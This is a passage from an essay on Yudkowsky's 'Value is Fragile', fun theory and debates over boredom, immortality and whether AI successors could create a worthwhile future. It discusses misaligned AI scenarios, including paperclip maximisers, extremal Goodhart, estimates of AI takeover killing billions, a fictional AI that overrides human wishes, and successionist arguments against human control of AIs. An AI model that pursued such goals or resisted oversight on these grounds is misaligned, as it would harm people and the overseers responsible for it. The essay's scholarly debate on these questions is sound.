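The Busy Beaver problem also has a limit that Yudkowsky did not mention. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If those axioms are consistent, they cannot prove the Busy Beaver number for 748 states, so a mind that relied on them alone could prove no Busy Beaver number beyond the one for 747 states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that it would not even reach 20. Stronger axioms would move the limit but not remove it. In February 2026, bbchallenge's monthly bulletin, *TMBR*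 (2026), announced a 493-state machine that never halts, a fact that set theory cannot prove even with a powerful extra axiom. The supply of new mathematics is therefore endless, but a mind would have to keep adopting new first principles to reach it, and Yudkowsky had put the principles of reasoning among the things that should stay the same.

Several readers of *Complex Novelty* doubted that any of this would be fun. One said an eternity of proving useless theorems horrified him more than permanent bliss. Yudkowsky had granted that a life devoted to slightly larger Turing machines might not be an endless adventure, and said he was discussing only the amount of novelty, which is one part of what makes life worth living. Another reader imagined minds that could copy insights directly from one another. Only the first discoverer would need to make any effort, so an insight would have to be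 new to the whole civilisation to be fun, and satisfying everyone would take a far larger supply. The scenario is less far-fetched than it was in 2008, since bbchallenge says that AI has helped with a substantial portion of the undecided six-state machines.

### Whether a person could stay interested

The best-known argument that a person would run out of interests is much older than fun theory. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a Karel Čapek play about a 342-year-old woman whom an elixir of life has kept at age 42. Everything has become joyless to her, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought that anyone's life would eventually become joyless in this way. He distinguished desires that take continued life for granted, such as wanting food or pain relief, from categorical desires, which give people a reason to go on living. He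 argued that only so many things can make sense to a person with a particular character, and that eventually they will all have happened. Supporters of life extension published a reply in the magazine Cryonics (1991).

Williams and Yudkowsky both think boredom is the right response to a life that has nothing more to offer, and that a mind that never changes will eventually reach that point. A mind of fixed finite size has only finitely many possible states, so in a literally endless life it must eventually return to one it has been in before. Williams concluded that it is good that people die, while Yudkowsky concluded that people should grow.

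Williams also held that a stable set of categorical desires is part of what makes somebody the same person over time. If so, people who escaped boredom by outgrowing their desires would not survive, and someone else would live on in their place. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) doubt that identity requires this much stability. The objection also matters less to someone who cares more about whether the future is good than about surviving to see it.

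John Martin Fischer had first answered Williams in 1994 by dividing pleasures into two sorts. Some exhaust themselves, so a person has no wish to repeat them. Others, such as good food, music and sex, are repeatable and just as enjoyable after a suitable gap. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. They also think that people who fear running out of projects are picturing a library with a fixed number of books, whereas new diseases keep appearing and people go on writing novels. Scientists could one day know all the fundamental truths of physics, but Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin see no reason why applying those truths should ever become dull. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that physics can stay the same as long as what people do with it keeps changing. Big Questions Online's essay *How Does a Belief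 in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (2014) suggests that writing novels could still be a challenge after a billion years.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin disagree with fun theory about what people get out of an experience. The philosopher Shelly Kagan had argued that after billions of works of art, a person would have got what there is to get out of them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this treats art as a source of information. Nobody says that they have had many friends and have now got what there is to get out of friendship. The reply applies equally to Yudkowsky's idea that an activity gets old once there is nothing left to learn from it. If they are right, a person with thirty pleasures, each enjoyable again within a month, could enjoy a different one every day without ever tiring of them, even while learning nothing.

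Yudkowsky would presumably say that such a life, like the table legs, is not a worthy use of a human mind. Fischer grants that it lacks much of what people value, and claims only that the person living it would have a reason to prefer it to death. His argument does not extend to a mind that replays one experience without a break, because he relies throughout on variety and breaks. People need both because they tire of things, and there is a further dispute about whether a mind that never tired would lose anything without them.

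1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes other replies to Williams. Some philosophers hold that certain desires, such as those for knowledge, love or self-improvement, can never run out. Others suggest that people could renew old desires by forgetting that they had satisfied them. Forgetting raises a problem for fun theory if novelty depends on what a mind knows now. Someone who forgot the Rubik's Cube every night could then make the same discovery every morning, and a future made up of such days would count as full of novelty. Yudkowsky can avoid that result by counting everything the mind has ever known, and some of his writing suggests that he would. In his nightmare about understanding intelligence too well, he could escape eternal boredom only by removing that knowledge and the memories that led to it, and he believes he would then no longer exist as himself.

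How serious a problem boredom would be depends on how long people would live. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin cite an estimate that a person immune to ageing and disease would live for 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. Neither Williams's argument nor *Complex Novelty* gives much reason to think that the world would run out of interesting things in that time, though a particular person might lose interest. The philosopher A. G. Gorman argues that the best version of Williams's case supports a weaker conclusion than his, that some people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living forever but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That caution is reasonable for people as they are now. People who could redesign themselves would not have to bet, but their surest way to avoid boredom would be to reprogram what interests them, as Peer did.

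### When nobody needs to feel bored

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines life after technology has solved humanity's practical problems. People could edit their own minds, so anyone who felt bored could stop feeling that way. He therefore separates the feeling of boredom from the question of whether a life is objectively uninteresting. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, explains that a difficulty remains because people might feel happy and full of purpose, and those feelings might be wrong.

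Peer fits this description. Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree that a person's fascination with something doesn't prove it is interesting, so they need another test of whether a life is interesting. Yudkowsky's test is whether the person keeps learning from it. He wouldn't say that every possible mind must accept this test. On his account of value, calling Peer's life dull means judging it by human standards, which still apply after Peer has edited himself not to find it dull.

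Bostrom also asks whether interest could run out. According to *deep utopia* (2024), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, he considers both very long lives and astronomical populations. Population size matters only if novelty is counted across the whole civilisation, in which case later lives will mostly duplicate earlier ones. If novelty is counted within each life, a trillion people can each try the Rubik's Cube for the first time without reducing anyone else's fun.

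The fragility argument seems to need the second way of counting. Suppose a successor filled the galaxies with separate minds, gave each one the best possible experience once, and then ended that mind. No mind would repeat anything or feel bored, yet the universe would contain the same experience over and over. Anyone who objects to that sameness must want variety across the whole universe and not only within each life. Yudkowsky defined novelty as something learnable that earlier insights do not cover, but he did not say whose insights count.

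## The longer list of what a good future must keep

Yudkowsky thought a good future would need more than novelty. Three days before *Value is Fragile*, he condensed fun theory into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for authors and futurists who want to imagine a future that people would enjoy living in. The list is an obvious place to look for values whose loss alone could empty the future, though most of the laws describe things that people could lose and still live well.

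### What the laws ask for

About eight of the laws are tips on how to imagine or write about a better world, and most of the others describe what it would contain. Yudkowsky did not sort them, but they cover roughly seven subjects.

He begins with challenge and skill. Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and he thinks the same is true of a life. He wants a good future to clear away drudgery and make room for difficult things worth doing. People would do these things with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they knew how to build. Hunter-gatherers, for example, played flutes they had carved themselves. Writers of futuristic utopias tend to give people more and more buttons that do things they understand less and less.

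Each person's life should also keep getting better, in ways they look forward to but can't predict in detail. Yudkowsky gives no separate argument for this in the list, but his first law suggests one. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he will never have to work again and will walk on streets of gold, but two months later he might not be having much fun. People get used to any single improvement, so a long life needs new ones.

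The law on bodies and senses is based on the fact that human beings are adapted to the savanna. They would do better in surroundings that resemble it more than a windowless office does. Alternatively, they could change their bodies and brains until some other complicated environment engages them just as fully.

Yudkowsky wants people to plan their own lives, and he worries that a benevolent power could arrange everything so well that nobody needs to. His solution is to carefully choose stable rules that are the same for everyone, and then leave individual lives alone. He distinguishes control from having more options. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so someone who can take only one of many attractive paths may dwell on the others. An offer to skip a challenge also makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who refuses. He would put the most dangerous options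 behind locks so difficult that anyone able to open one would probably know better than to misuse what was inside.

Yudkowsky argues that vastly superior minds should keep off the human playing field, because most people dislike being overshadowed. His fictional examples are C. S. Lewis's Narnia and the Culture of Iain M. Banks's novels, where gods or godlike machines take the leading role away from the human characters. People can also overshadow each other, though to a lesser degree. Our ancestors lived in bands of around 50, where it was fairly easy to be the best at something, but few people can manage that among six billion.

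Other people are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and sympathy makes dealing with them unlike operating a machine. If people needed each other less, their lives would be simpler, and Yudkowsky considers that a step backwards. He warns in particular against giving everyone a perfect artificial romantic partner.

Lastly, people should care about something besides themselves. This is harder to arrange than it sounds, because altruists today mostly notice people in desperate danger, and a good future would have few of them. Its inhabitants would have to care about friends, family, truth, freedom and shared projects instead.

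Yudkowsky leaves readers to work out how a world could satisfy all the laws at once, and some of them conflict. For example, he suggests that people could live alongside superior minds if somebody altered their emotions so that they no longer minded being unnecessary. But he also advises changing the environment before changing anyone's mind, and preferring small mental changes to big ones. A world without unbearable pain or crippling accidents might well need a powerful protector, which would then have to avoid overshadowing the people it protected. He also says the list is incomplete, since he had not happened to write about humour, for instance, and he thinks a world without laughter would be sad.

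### Why sympathy is on the short list

The laws overlap only partly with Yudkowsky's short list of sympathy, boredom and consciousness in *In Praise of Boredom*. None of the 31 laws requires consciousness, and sympathy appears only as part of the reason for keeping people involved with each other. The laws describe a world that would suit people who are already conscious, sympathetic and capable of boredom, while the short list describes what minds must be like for such a world to suit anybody.

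*Sympathetic Minds* (2009) makes the case for sympathy. Yudkowsky argues that a brain is too complicated for anyone to work out a theory of it from scratch, as they might with a car. Instead, people predict each other by making their own, similar brain behave like the other person's and seeing what happens. Yudkowsky calls this empathy and connects it with mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. Sympathy is a further step that changes what people want. A person who sympathizes smiles because someone else is smiling and winces because they wince.

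He suggests that sympathy began with parents and siblings. A mother who hurts when her child hurts will help it in many situations, without needing a separate instinct for each. Later, the same trait helped people keep allies. Vampire bats maintain their alliances with a more specific habit, feeding blood to one another, but someone who shares a friend's feelings will do many more kinds of favour. The machinery for empathy already existed, whereas evolving a more abstract wish for relatives to get what they want would have required some built-in definition of wanting.

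An artificial mind could do without all this by running a separate model of a human being, never putting itself into a similar state. A paperclip maximiser that still needed human help would study people as one studies a machine with levers, and it might display a smile to influence them. Yudkowsky thinks that a fair number of evolved aliens could have sympathy, since it evolved in humans and could evolve again. Aliens without it might trade with humans and keep treaties for fear of reprisals, but they would never be friends with humans or with each other.

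That explains why humans could not get close to such aliens, but it is a weaker reason to think their future would be worth little. One reader asked whether Yudkowsky had described a human sociopath, and he replied that sociopaths may have empathy without sympathy. Another pointed out that people can still feel sympathy for sociopaths, which suggests that a life can matter even if the person living it cares for nobody. A whole civilisation of such people might be far worse than one living among ordinary people, but Yudkowsky doesn't argue for this separately.

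In another reply, he said that the friendly machine he had in mind would be a tool without feelings. It would not feel sympathy for humans, and its goals would take the place of sympathy. A mind with neither sympathy nor consciousness could therefore run an excellent future, if its goals called for a world full of people who had both. The short list applies to those who live in the future, not necessarily to whoever is in charge of it.

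### Which losses could be fatal

Yudkowsky does not say which of the 31 laws matter most. One way to judge is to look at laws the present world already breaks. Many people work in windowless offices, and hardly anyone can talk a national government out of a bad decision. Pleasure and pain are also poorly balanced, and Yudkowsky points out that an unskilled torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than a very skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes. Most people still find their lives worth living. Losses on this scale make a future worse but not worthless, and the same is presumably true if an excellent life never gets any better.

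This test can't settle every case, because the present world breaks the laws only in part and no powerful mind is trying to break them completely. An optimiser that gave no weight to people's control over their lives might script every minute for them. Nobody has lived like that, so experience is little guide to how bad it would be. If the optimiser scripted people's thoughts too, there might be nobody left to live those lives, but if it scripted only their circumstances, they could still love each other and discover things.

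Three other losses look more dangerous. One is the loss of novelty, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave in his thought experiment about a mind without boredom. Another is the loss of human ties, if it went so far that people no longer responded to each other as minds. The third is the loss of care for anything outside oneself. A person with no such care would not object to the false discoveries and imaginary friends of Yudkowsky's self-made experience machine. Yudkowsky's own choices are close to these three, but they also include consciousness, which the laws take for granted.

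### A near miss on Mars

On 21 January 2009, five days before he published the laws, Yudkowsky posted a short story called *Failed Utopia #4-2*. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell with a younger body and finds an extremely beautiful stranger there. A withered figure explains that it is an artificial intelligence whose maker wanted it to make people happy and gave it 107 precautions, including never to lie and never to tamper with human minds. It has concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as specially designed partners could, so it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created ideal companions for both. This separates Stephen from his wife and daughter. Although the machine knows that people would have programmed it differently had they foreseen this, it wasn't programmed to take that into account.

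The new world does rather well by the laws. People no longer age, violence cannot kill them, and their bodies heal. They live in a pleasant climate with plenty of food but no industry, so they will have to reinvent science and technology for themselves. Nobody has edited their minds. The overshadowing machine also goes away, because one of its precautions makes it die once 90% of humanity has asked it to. The new world fails mainly on human relationships and people's control over their own lives. In the list, Yudkowsky accepts that what men and women want from each other often doesn't match, but he would change things only enough to make the problem solvable. He warns against solving it all at once, which is what the machine does.

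Several readers thought the world in the story was better than their own. Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. He then admitted that he would probably choose this one over the present himself, because people were dying and the change would allow more time to do better. He also liked a reader's word for it, "mehtopia", meaning a future much better than the present but much worse than it could be. A later post, *My favorite depiction of utopia*, lists the story among utopian or nearly utopian worlds.

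One reader was most horrified that, by the time the men had built spaceships, they would be too happy to want their old families back. If that is a loss, people's eventual contentment can't be the only measure of how well things have gone. The example of Peer and his table legs raises the same point. But a later comment, apparently by the same reader, described the change as a large gain on balance.

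The story therefore shows that a future can break an important law badly and still keep much of its worth. This future does so largely because the machine left human minds alone and then died, which put people with human values back in charge. If the machine had survived, it would have kept pursuing their happiness against their will. So the story is a better guide to the harm done by a single mistake than by permanent rule under a mind with slightly wrong goals.

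### Aliens who would abolish pain

The day after *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky began to publish *Three Worlds Collide*, a short novel in eight parts that he wrote partly to illustrate his views on the nature of morality. The crew of a human spaceship meets two alien species at an exploding star. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and die slowly, and believe this is right. The Super Happy People have abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict, and they feel the suffering of others so strongly that news of the Babyeaters disables most of their crew. The humans want to change the Babyeaters for the children's sake, then learn that the Super Happy People want to change humans for much the same reason.

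In *The Super Happy People*, the third part, an alien negotiator argues that humans prefer the absence of pain, yet hold complicated theories under which some pain is worth keeping. Human children have no such theories and only want the pain to stop. Akon, the human commander, replies that the aliens choose to share other people's pain, so they must agree that pain is sometimes better than pleasure. She answers that this is a side effect of a simple ability to feel whatever others feel, and that if her people met a species they could not cure, they would replace the side effect with an urge to help.

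A reader noticed that Akon had a better answer. The aliens had kept their own sympathetic pain because they didn't want to complicate a simple faculty. Humans could say they kept theirs because they didn't know how to remove it without damaging other things they valued. The point about children isn't decisive either, since children also protest at vaccinations. But parents defend vaccinations by their results, so anyone who defends pain the same way needs to name a result that people couldn't get without it.

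The aliens make their offer in *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth part. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Super Happy People would acquire a sense of humour, learn to make art that humans like and come to want more complex pleasures. Both species would also have extra offspring and eat most of them before they became conscious, to compensate the Babyeaters for sparing conscious children. Akon thinks the result would be "something less than human", though not by much, and is inclined to accept.

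In one ending, humanity accepts the offer. In the other, a crew member knocks Akon out, and the ship blows up a human colony's sun to cut the aliens' route to Earth. The colony's fifteen billion people have less than four hours to evacuate. Some readers thought a life without suffering was hardly bad enough to justify blowing up the sun. Others doubted that anybody could remove so much from a human mind and leave the rest intact.

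The offer's treatment of pain, at least, does not clearly break the laws. Yudkowsky describes two ways to correct the imbalance between pleasure and pain. One is to make pain bearable and proportionate, so that a careless person gets a blister and not a lifetime in a wheelchair. The other is to eliminate pain. He doesn't choose between them for the real world, and says only that a story can't do the second. The Super Happy People also don't obviously lack anything on his short list. They have excessive sympathy, and All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a wiki about storytelling, points out that they also have friends, create new things and make discoveries. Yudkowsky himself said that they were as nice as aliens could be while remaining opposed to human values.

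Somebody can therefore refuse the offer without believing that it would leave humanity with almost nothing. Suppose the human future will contain a hundred trillion people whose lives are equally valuable. Fifteen billion deaths would then remove 0.015% of its total value, so by this calculation blowing up the sun would be the better choice even if the aliens' changes would make human life only 0.1% worse. The calculation leaves out any objection to killing people for the sake of later generations. Still, a preference for the second ending is poor evidence that value is fragile, because a small loss spread over an enormous future would be enough to justify it.

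### Whose idea of fun?

Robin Hanson suspected that Yudkowsky had described his own boredom rather than humanity's, and readers gave examples to support him. Some people happily play Mario Kart, a simple racing game, thousands of times, while others need each new Final Fantasy, a series of long games with elaborate stories. Plenty of people go bowling every week. One reader proposed giving both kinds of player equal shares of the universe's resources. Those with simple tastes would use theirs more slowly and enjoy themselves for longer.

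Readers have questioned other laws too. Yudkowsky says that one great video game after another does not make a life story, because the episodes have no lasting consequences. A reader objected that people can discuss games, learn from them and play them together. Yudkowsky also predicts that parts of the modern world would horrify Benjamin Franklin because the world has improved since his day. Another reader asked how anyone could tell whether that was the reason or Franklin would be right to be horrified.

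One defence of boredom, in Yudkowsky's sense, was that it is a "far" value. The term comes from psychological research on how people tend to judge distant matters by abstract ideals and immediate ones by practical detail. People may sincerely want a future full of discovery and still spend this evening on a familiar game. If so, their habits don't show that they lack the ideal. But Yudkowsky, in his second law, warns against filling a utopia with things that people think they ought to enjoy but don't. His example is a heaven of endless hymns, which sounds dull, though believers can't easily admit it. Endless learning might be the same sort of ideal for someone who would rather go bowling.

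Yudkowsky tried to get beyond his own preferences. In *Building Weirdtopia* (2009), he recommends inventing a world that goes against one's sensibilities but is still arguably better than an ordinary utopia, and he says the exercise did him a lot of good. Some of the laws also rest on claims about how human beings evolved, which other people can check. But a person still has to judge whether the strange world is better, and facts about evolution don't settle that. The proposal to share out resources avoids much of the problem, because nobody has to decide whether bowlers or explorers have the better life. It requires only that whoever controls the resources is willing to let both groups have what they want.

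## Why unguided successors were judged worthless

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky mainly wanted to persuade people who held the cosmopolitan view he had once held. He has an imaginary critic argue their case. The critic can easily picture a galactic civilisation of agents nothing like humans, all finding great value and interest in their own goals. Humans might not enjoy living there, but the critic sees no reason to count that against it, and thinks that tying the future to the prejudices of one primitive species is bigotry.

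The view deserves to be taken seriously because people have long looked down on those who differ from them, usually with confidence. Earlier generations would have hated much of what their descendants now value, and few of those descendants wish the earlier generations had got their way. This history gives people some reason to distrust their own distaste for a strange future.

### What cosmopolitans take for granted

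Yudkowsky also hoped for a future full of strange beings, so he doesn't defend the human form or human customs. He replies that the critic has pictured a civilisation that already meets a long list of human requirements. Its members are conscious, enjoy their lives, pursue different projects and deal with one another. These things seem too obvious to count as values. When people try to be cosmopolitan, he says, they give up only the preferences that look human on the surface.

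To show the remaining preferences, Yudkowsky describes an outcome that almost any cosmopolitan would reject, in which an unconscious optimiser turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. The preference for conscious beings who learn, discover and choose freely exists in human brains just as a taste for sugar does, and a paperclip maximiser has no reason to share it. He adds that once he understood this, he felt less ashamed of values that had seemed provincial.

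A reader of the post inferred that someone could admire an alien mind without admiring what it makes. A paperclip maximiser would fill the universe with paperclips, not with more paperclip maximisers, so even someone who found the machine fascinating would have only one interesting object among a great many dull ones.

Another reader argued that complete openness to other values undermines itself. If some aliens value trampling on everybody else's values, a person who respects all values equally has to respect that one too, and so has no grounds for objecting to the trampling. But few cosmopolitans respect all values equally. A moderate one could give great weight to other minds' goals and still hold that a good successor must be conscious and have a varied life. Yudkowsky does not object to that ideal, but he denies that such a successor will arise unless somebody works to create it.

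### From nearly right to arbitrary

The judgment that unguided successors would be worthless seems to follow easily from the fragility claim. According to that claim, a mind with every human value but one can produce a worthless future. A mind whose goals nobody chose carefully will probably lack many human values, so it should fail far more often.

This step works only if the critical values are rare among minds that don't get them from humans. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a worthwhile future requires three values: novelty, contact with reality and consciousness. A careful copy of human values with a 95% chance of getting each one right would keep all three about 86% of the time. A mind with a 1% chance of acquiring each would have all three one time in a million. But if something about the way minds arise gave each value an even chance, one mind in eight would have all three.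 If the values also tended to occur together, the share could approach a half.

Claims about successors with "slightly wrong" values also need different evidence from claims about successors with "arbitrary" ones. We can learn little about a successor with nearly human values from the example of a universe of paperclips, and the thought experiment about a mind without boredom doesn't show how often minds will have arbitrary goals. Yudkowsky tends to conflate the two, describing the result as paperclips whether human values vanish altogether or are only disturbed "in the wrong dimension".

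Carlsmith discusses an argument that slightly wrong goals would turn out as bad as arbitrary ones. It is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Suppose a machine's goals are close enough to human values that the two agree about ordinary outcomes. The machine then searches an enormous range of possible outcomes for the one that scores highest by its own goals. That outcome will probably lie far outside the range in which the two agree, so its high score is no evidence that humans would value it. Humans should expect to like it about as much as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down, and it applies only to a mind that optimises very hard.

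### Aliens compared with machines

Yudkowsky estimated how likely evolved aliens and a paperclip maximiser were to have human-style boredom, and gave similar rough estimates for pleasure and humour.

| Trait | Evolved aliens | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Boredom that wants a steady trickle of novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

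Yudkowsky thought aliens would probably have pleasure and pain because natural selection would produce learning from rewards more easily than reasoning about consequences. He was less sure about boredom. Nervous systems commonly get used to whatever is repeated, but humans have also come to value novelty, and another species might not. He gave no reasons for his estimates about the machine. One reader complained about the lack of supporting arguments and could not see why humour mattered. Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere that a world without laughter would be sad. If so, humour matters a little, and by his own estimate most alien civilisations would be missing something good, but he didn't think this alone would make them worthless.

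Aliens get better estimates than the machine on two of the three traits, although neither inherits anything from humans, so the verdict can't rest on a successor being non-human. The estimates, like the potential alien friends in *In Praise of Boredom*, also fit badly with the thesis that a worthwhile future requires detailed inheritance from human morals.

Some years later, another reader pressed this point using the example of octopuses. The reader valued octopus lives less than human lives but more than paperclips. The reader argued that animals that feel pleasure and pain keep evolving independently, and that the values they would reach on reflection are not random. Anyone who thinks only human descendants can create value must also say which of humanity's relatives and ancestors count, and whether chimpanzees and *Homo erectus* are among them.

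Two other readers disagreed about the example. One imagined a switch that determined whether human extinction would be followed by a civilisation of intelligent octopuses with art and science, or by nothing, and would give up something to get the octopuses. The other judged a future partly by whether he could live in it and find it fun, and thought an octopus future would be worth almost nothing. Choosing between octopuses and nothing tests the thesis better than asking whether an octopus civilisation would be as good as a human one, because a future can be much worse than ours and still much better than an empty universe.

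A similar comparison, this time about kindness, came up in 2023 in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a post by Nate Soares of MIRI. Kindness here meant caring at least slightly about what weaker creatures want. The AI researcher Paul Christiano understood Yudkowsky to believe that human kindness depended on many evolutionary accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. On this view, perhaps 5% of alien species would be kind, and almost no systems produced by machine learning would be.

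Christiano found this unconvincing. Any trait looks like a string of accidents if you list everything that led to it, so the list persuades only people who already think kindness is rare. Humans are the only such minds anyone has observed, and they do care a little about weaker creatures. One summary of his argument was that the peculiarities of human evolution might justify lowering the odds of kindness from 50% to 10%, but not to 0.1%. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Kindness towards existing people also settles only part of the matter, because a machine could leave humanity a small corner of the universe and fill the rest with something dull.

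### Hanson's dissent

Robin Hanson commented on the original post that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with their grand conclusion. He asked whether human-like values had arisen by luck, and whether good values became unlikely only in the stage after ours. Yudkowsky answered that humans judge evolution's path by the values it gave them. Another reader clarified that evolution was very unlikely to produce exactly the values humans have, but that a species was always likely to approve of whatever values it had.

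But if nearly every species would approve of its own values, human approval of human values doesn't show that they are better than others by any standard but the human one. Yudkowsky accepts this, because he thinks humans have no other standard. That still leaves open how much change in values people should accept. According to Carlsmith, Hanson accuses those who worry about AI of treating AIs as outsiders and seeking too much control over the values that steer the future. If the objection to AIs is that their values will differ too much from ours, it seems to apply to future humans as well, since nobody expects them to keep today's values.

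In the 2023 discussion, Christiano thought Soares had misunderstood Hanson and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who welcomes AI successors. In what he considered a fairer summary of their view, humans and AIs will probably want different things, and humans would naturally prefer to get their own way. But humans shouldn't make enormous sacrifices for that, or keep AIs in permanent servitude, because they wouldn't want such treatment if the positions were reversed. People today have also benefited from changes in values that their ancestors might have wanted to prevent. On this view, the paperclip example weakens the case for respecting AIs only because it rests on the unrealistic assumption that what they create will be sterile.

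Hanson can therefore agree that a sterile universe would be worthless but deny that humanity is likely to get one. But the appeal to history is weaker than it looks, because every past change in human values took place among people who could be bored, felt sympathy and were conscious. Those changes show that values can change a great deal while these traits remain, but provide very little evidence about what would happen if one of them were lost.

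### Whether other people's values would pass

A reader in 2009 suspected that people's values also differ enough to be worrying. He wrote that a future could preserve human morals and still horrify him, though it would be better than a galaxy of paperclips. Carlsmith develops this worry at length. Yudkowsky doesn't trust God or nature to make the future good, but he does trust human hearts, at least compared with machines. Carlsmith asks what justifies even that much trust, and calls withdrawing it a deeper atheism.

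The extremal Goodhart argument leaves open how large a difference in values has to be before it applies. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think alike in many ways and agree about most everyday questions. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Carlsmith wonders whether the classical utilitarians might then split over which kind of pleasure is best, so that each faction's ideal universe seemed as worthless as paperclips to the others. Pure egoists would disagree even more, since each wants good things for himself.

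Carlsmith says the idea that people would come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough is a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also notes that the usual reasons to doubt that a machine's values would turn out well also apply to people. Yudkowsky says that contact with reality corrects false beliefs but not a utility function, so a mind that reflects on its goals could settle on many different ones. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be messy bundles of drives whose final goals depend on how they happen to resolve their internal conflicts, which also seems true of human minds.

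Taken to the limit, the argument would imply that each person should trust nobody else with the future. It might even rule out trusting their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love could change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and that if differences between humans don't ruin the future, some differences between humans and AIs may not either.

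Yudkowsky never claimed that every difference in values is fatal, so he could reply that only a few values are critical and that humans share those. But some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, so some humans seem to lack one of the critical values.

Carlsmith suspects that much of the trouble comes from imagining anybody with complete power over the universe. People with different values live together partly because laws, incentives and rival powers restrain them, whatever they would do with complete power. He doesn't think sharing power is enough by itself, because a universe divided among makers of paperclips, staples and drawing pins might be only a little better than one full of paperclips. Somebody who cares about good things must also have enough power to protect them.

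A commenter on the essay thought this still conceded too much. He argued that if adding powerful agents with different values always made life worse for those already here, population growth would too. But he doubted that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. He made an exception for AIs that were warlike or naturally banded together against humans, the cases that most worry Yudkowsky.

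### What today's advocates want from a successor

The wish for AIs to succeed humans is now called successionism, a term that *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, credits to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The essay argues against successionism and divides it into two views. Control successionists want AIs to steer the future instead of humans. Experiential successionists think a universe of only AIs, with no humans or other organic life, could be at least as good as a human one. Someone could hold the first view without the second, for example by hoping for AIs that look after a world full of people.

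Sutton has argued mainly that succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it without fear. Daniel Faggella says more about what a successor should be like. The Trajectory's *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures* is an episode in his "Worthy Successor" podcast series, which is about the kinds of posthuman intelligence that deserve to steer the future. Faggella wants such a mind to be conscious and autopoietic, meaning that it keeps developing new powers and exploring on its own. He calls what he hopes will grow "potentia".

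Faggella and Yudkowsky agree more than one might expect. Both require consciousness, and a mind that keeps exploring, as Faggella wants, could not spend the rest of time on a single experience. Faggella doesn't require boredom or the particular pleasures in fun theory. *Alignment and succession* criticizes him for placing little value on human happiness, love and meaning compared with what might be possible. But he wouldn't accept just any successor, so he faces Yudkowsky's question about where the qualities he wants will come from.

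The essay also argues against basing all value on one abstract quantity. Some technologists say that complexity is what ultimately matters. By one standard measure, the length of the shortest computer program that can produce something, random noise is the most complex. If they choose entropy, a measure of disorder, the ideal universe is a thin cloud of gas. The essay suggests that a made-up word like "potentia" avoids such results only by being vague. A commenter who defended Faggella read the term as life growing more complex while respecting people's individuality, and wanted a long public discussion of what should shape the future, including whether to ask for curiosity and openness to experience.

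Two other commenters were open to AI successors for different reasons. One cared no more about the humans of ten thousand years from now than about a civilisation of AIs, because he expected neither to share his values. Another could imagine a person choosing an AI as an heir in place of children because it was compassionate, intelligent and poetic. The second example supports Yudkowsky's claim that people who welcome successors usually judge them by human standards. The first view is harder for him to answer, because someone who already expects human values to disappear loses less if machines replace humans.

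Nick Bostrom has proposed a different standard, based on the norms of a "cosmic host", his term for powerful beings elsewhere, such as advanced alien civilisations, that might govern the wider universe. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) explains that, on his account, aligning an AI doesn't mean limiting it to preserving parochial values. Yudkowsky would presumably ask why humans should care about the host's norms, and any answer would have to appeal to something humans already value, even if only their safety.

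Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case against unguided successors in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument does not assume that anyone picks goals at random. Companies train AI systems without designing their drives, and the resulting drives may be only loosely related to what the trainers wanted. Similarly, evolution gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, but humans later invented sweeteners with almost no calories.

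Ben Goertzel, who has worked on artificial general intelligence since the 1990s, replied that same year. He granted that a powerful mind could in principle have almost any goals, but thought this was weak evidence about the minds people will actually build. He argued that systems that learn from human culture and develop among people should pick up related values.

Goertzel's reply is stronger against the claim that machine goals will be arbitrary than against the claim that they will be slightly wrong. Training could pass on most of what humans care about and still leave out something important, as the sweetener example suggests. The successor would then share most of its makers' values, and the comparison with paperclips would no longer show that its future was worthless.

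## The case that any capable mind would seek novelty

If a taste for novelty comes with intelligence, nobody needs to build it into the machines that succeed us. A successor with almost any goals would keep trying new things, because a mind that never did would be bad at getting what it wanted. A future of one experience repeated forever would then be unlikely, even if people built the machines carelessly. In *Value is Fragile*, an imaginary critic argues that any mind without our dislike of repetition "will fail to thrive in the universe and be eliminated". Several of Yudkowsky's readers understood his reply about evolution and exploration but still thought he was wrong.

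### Getting stuck
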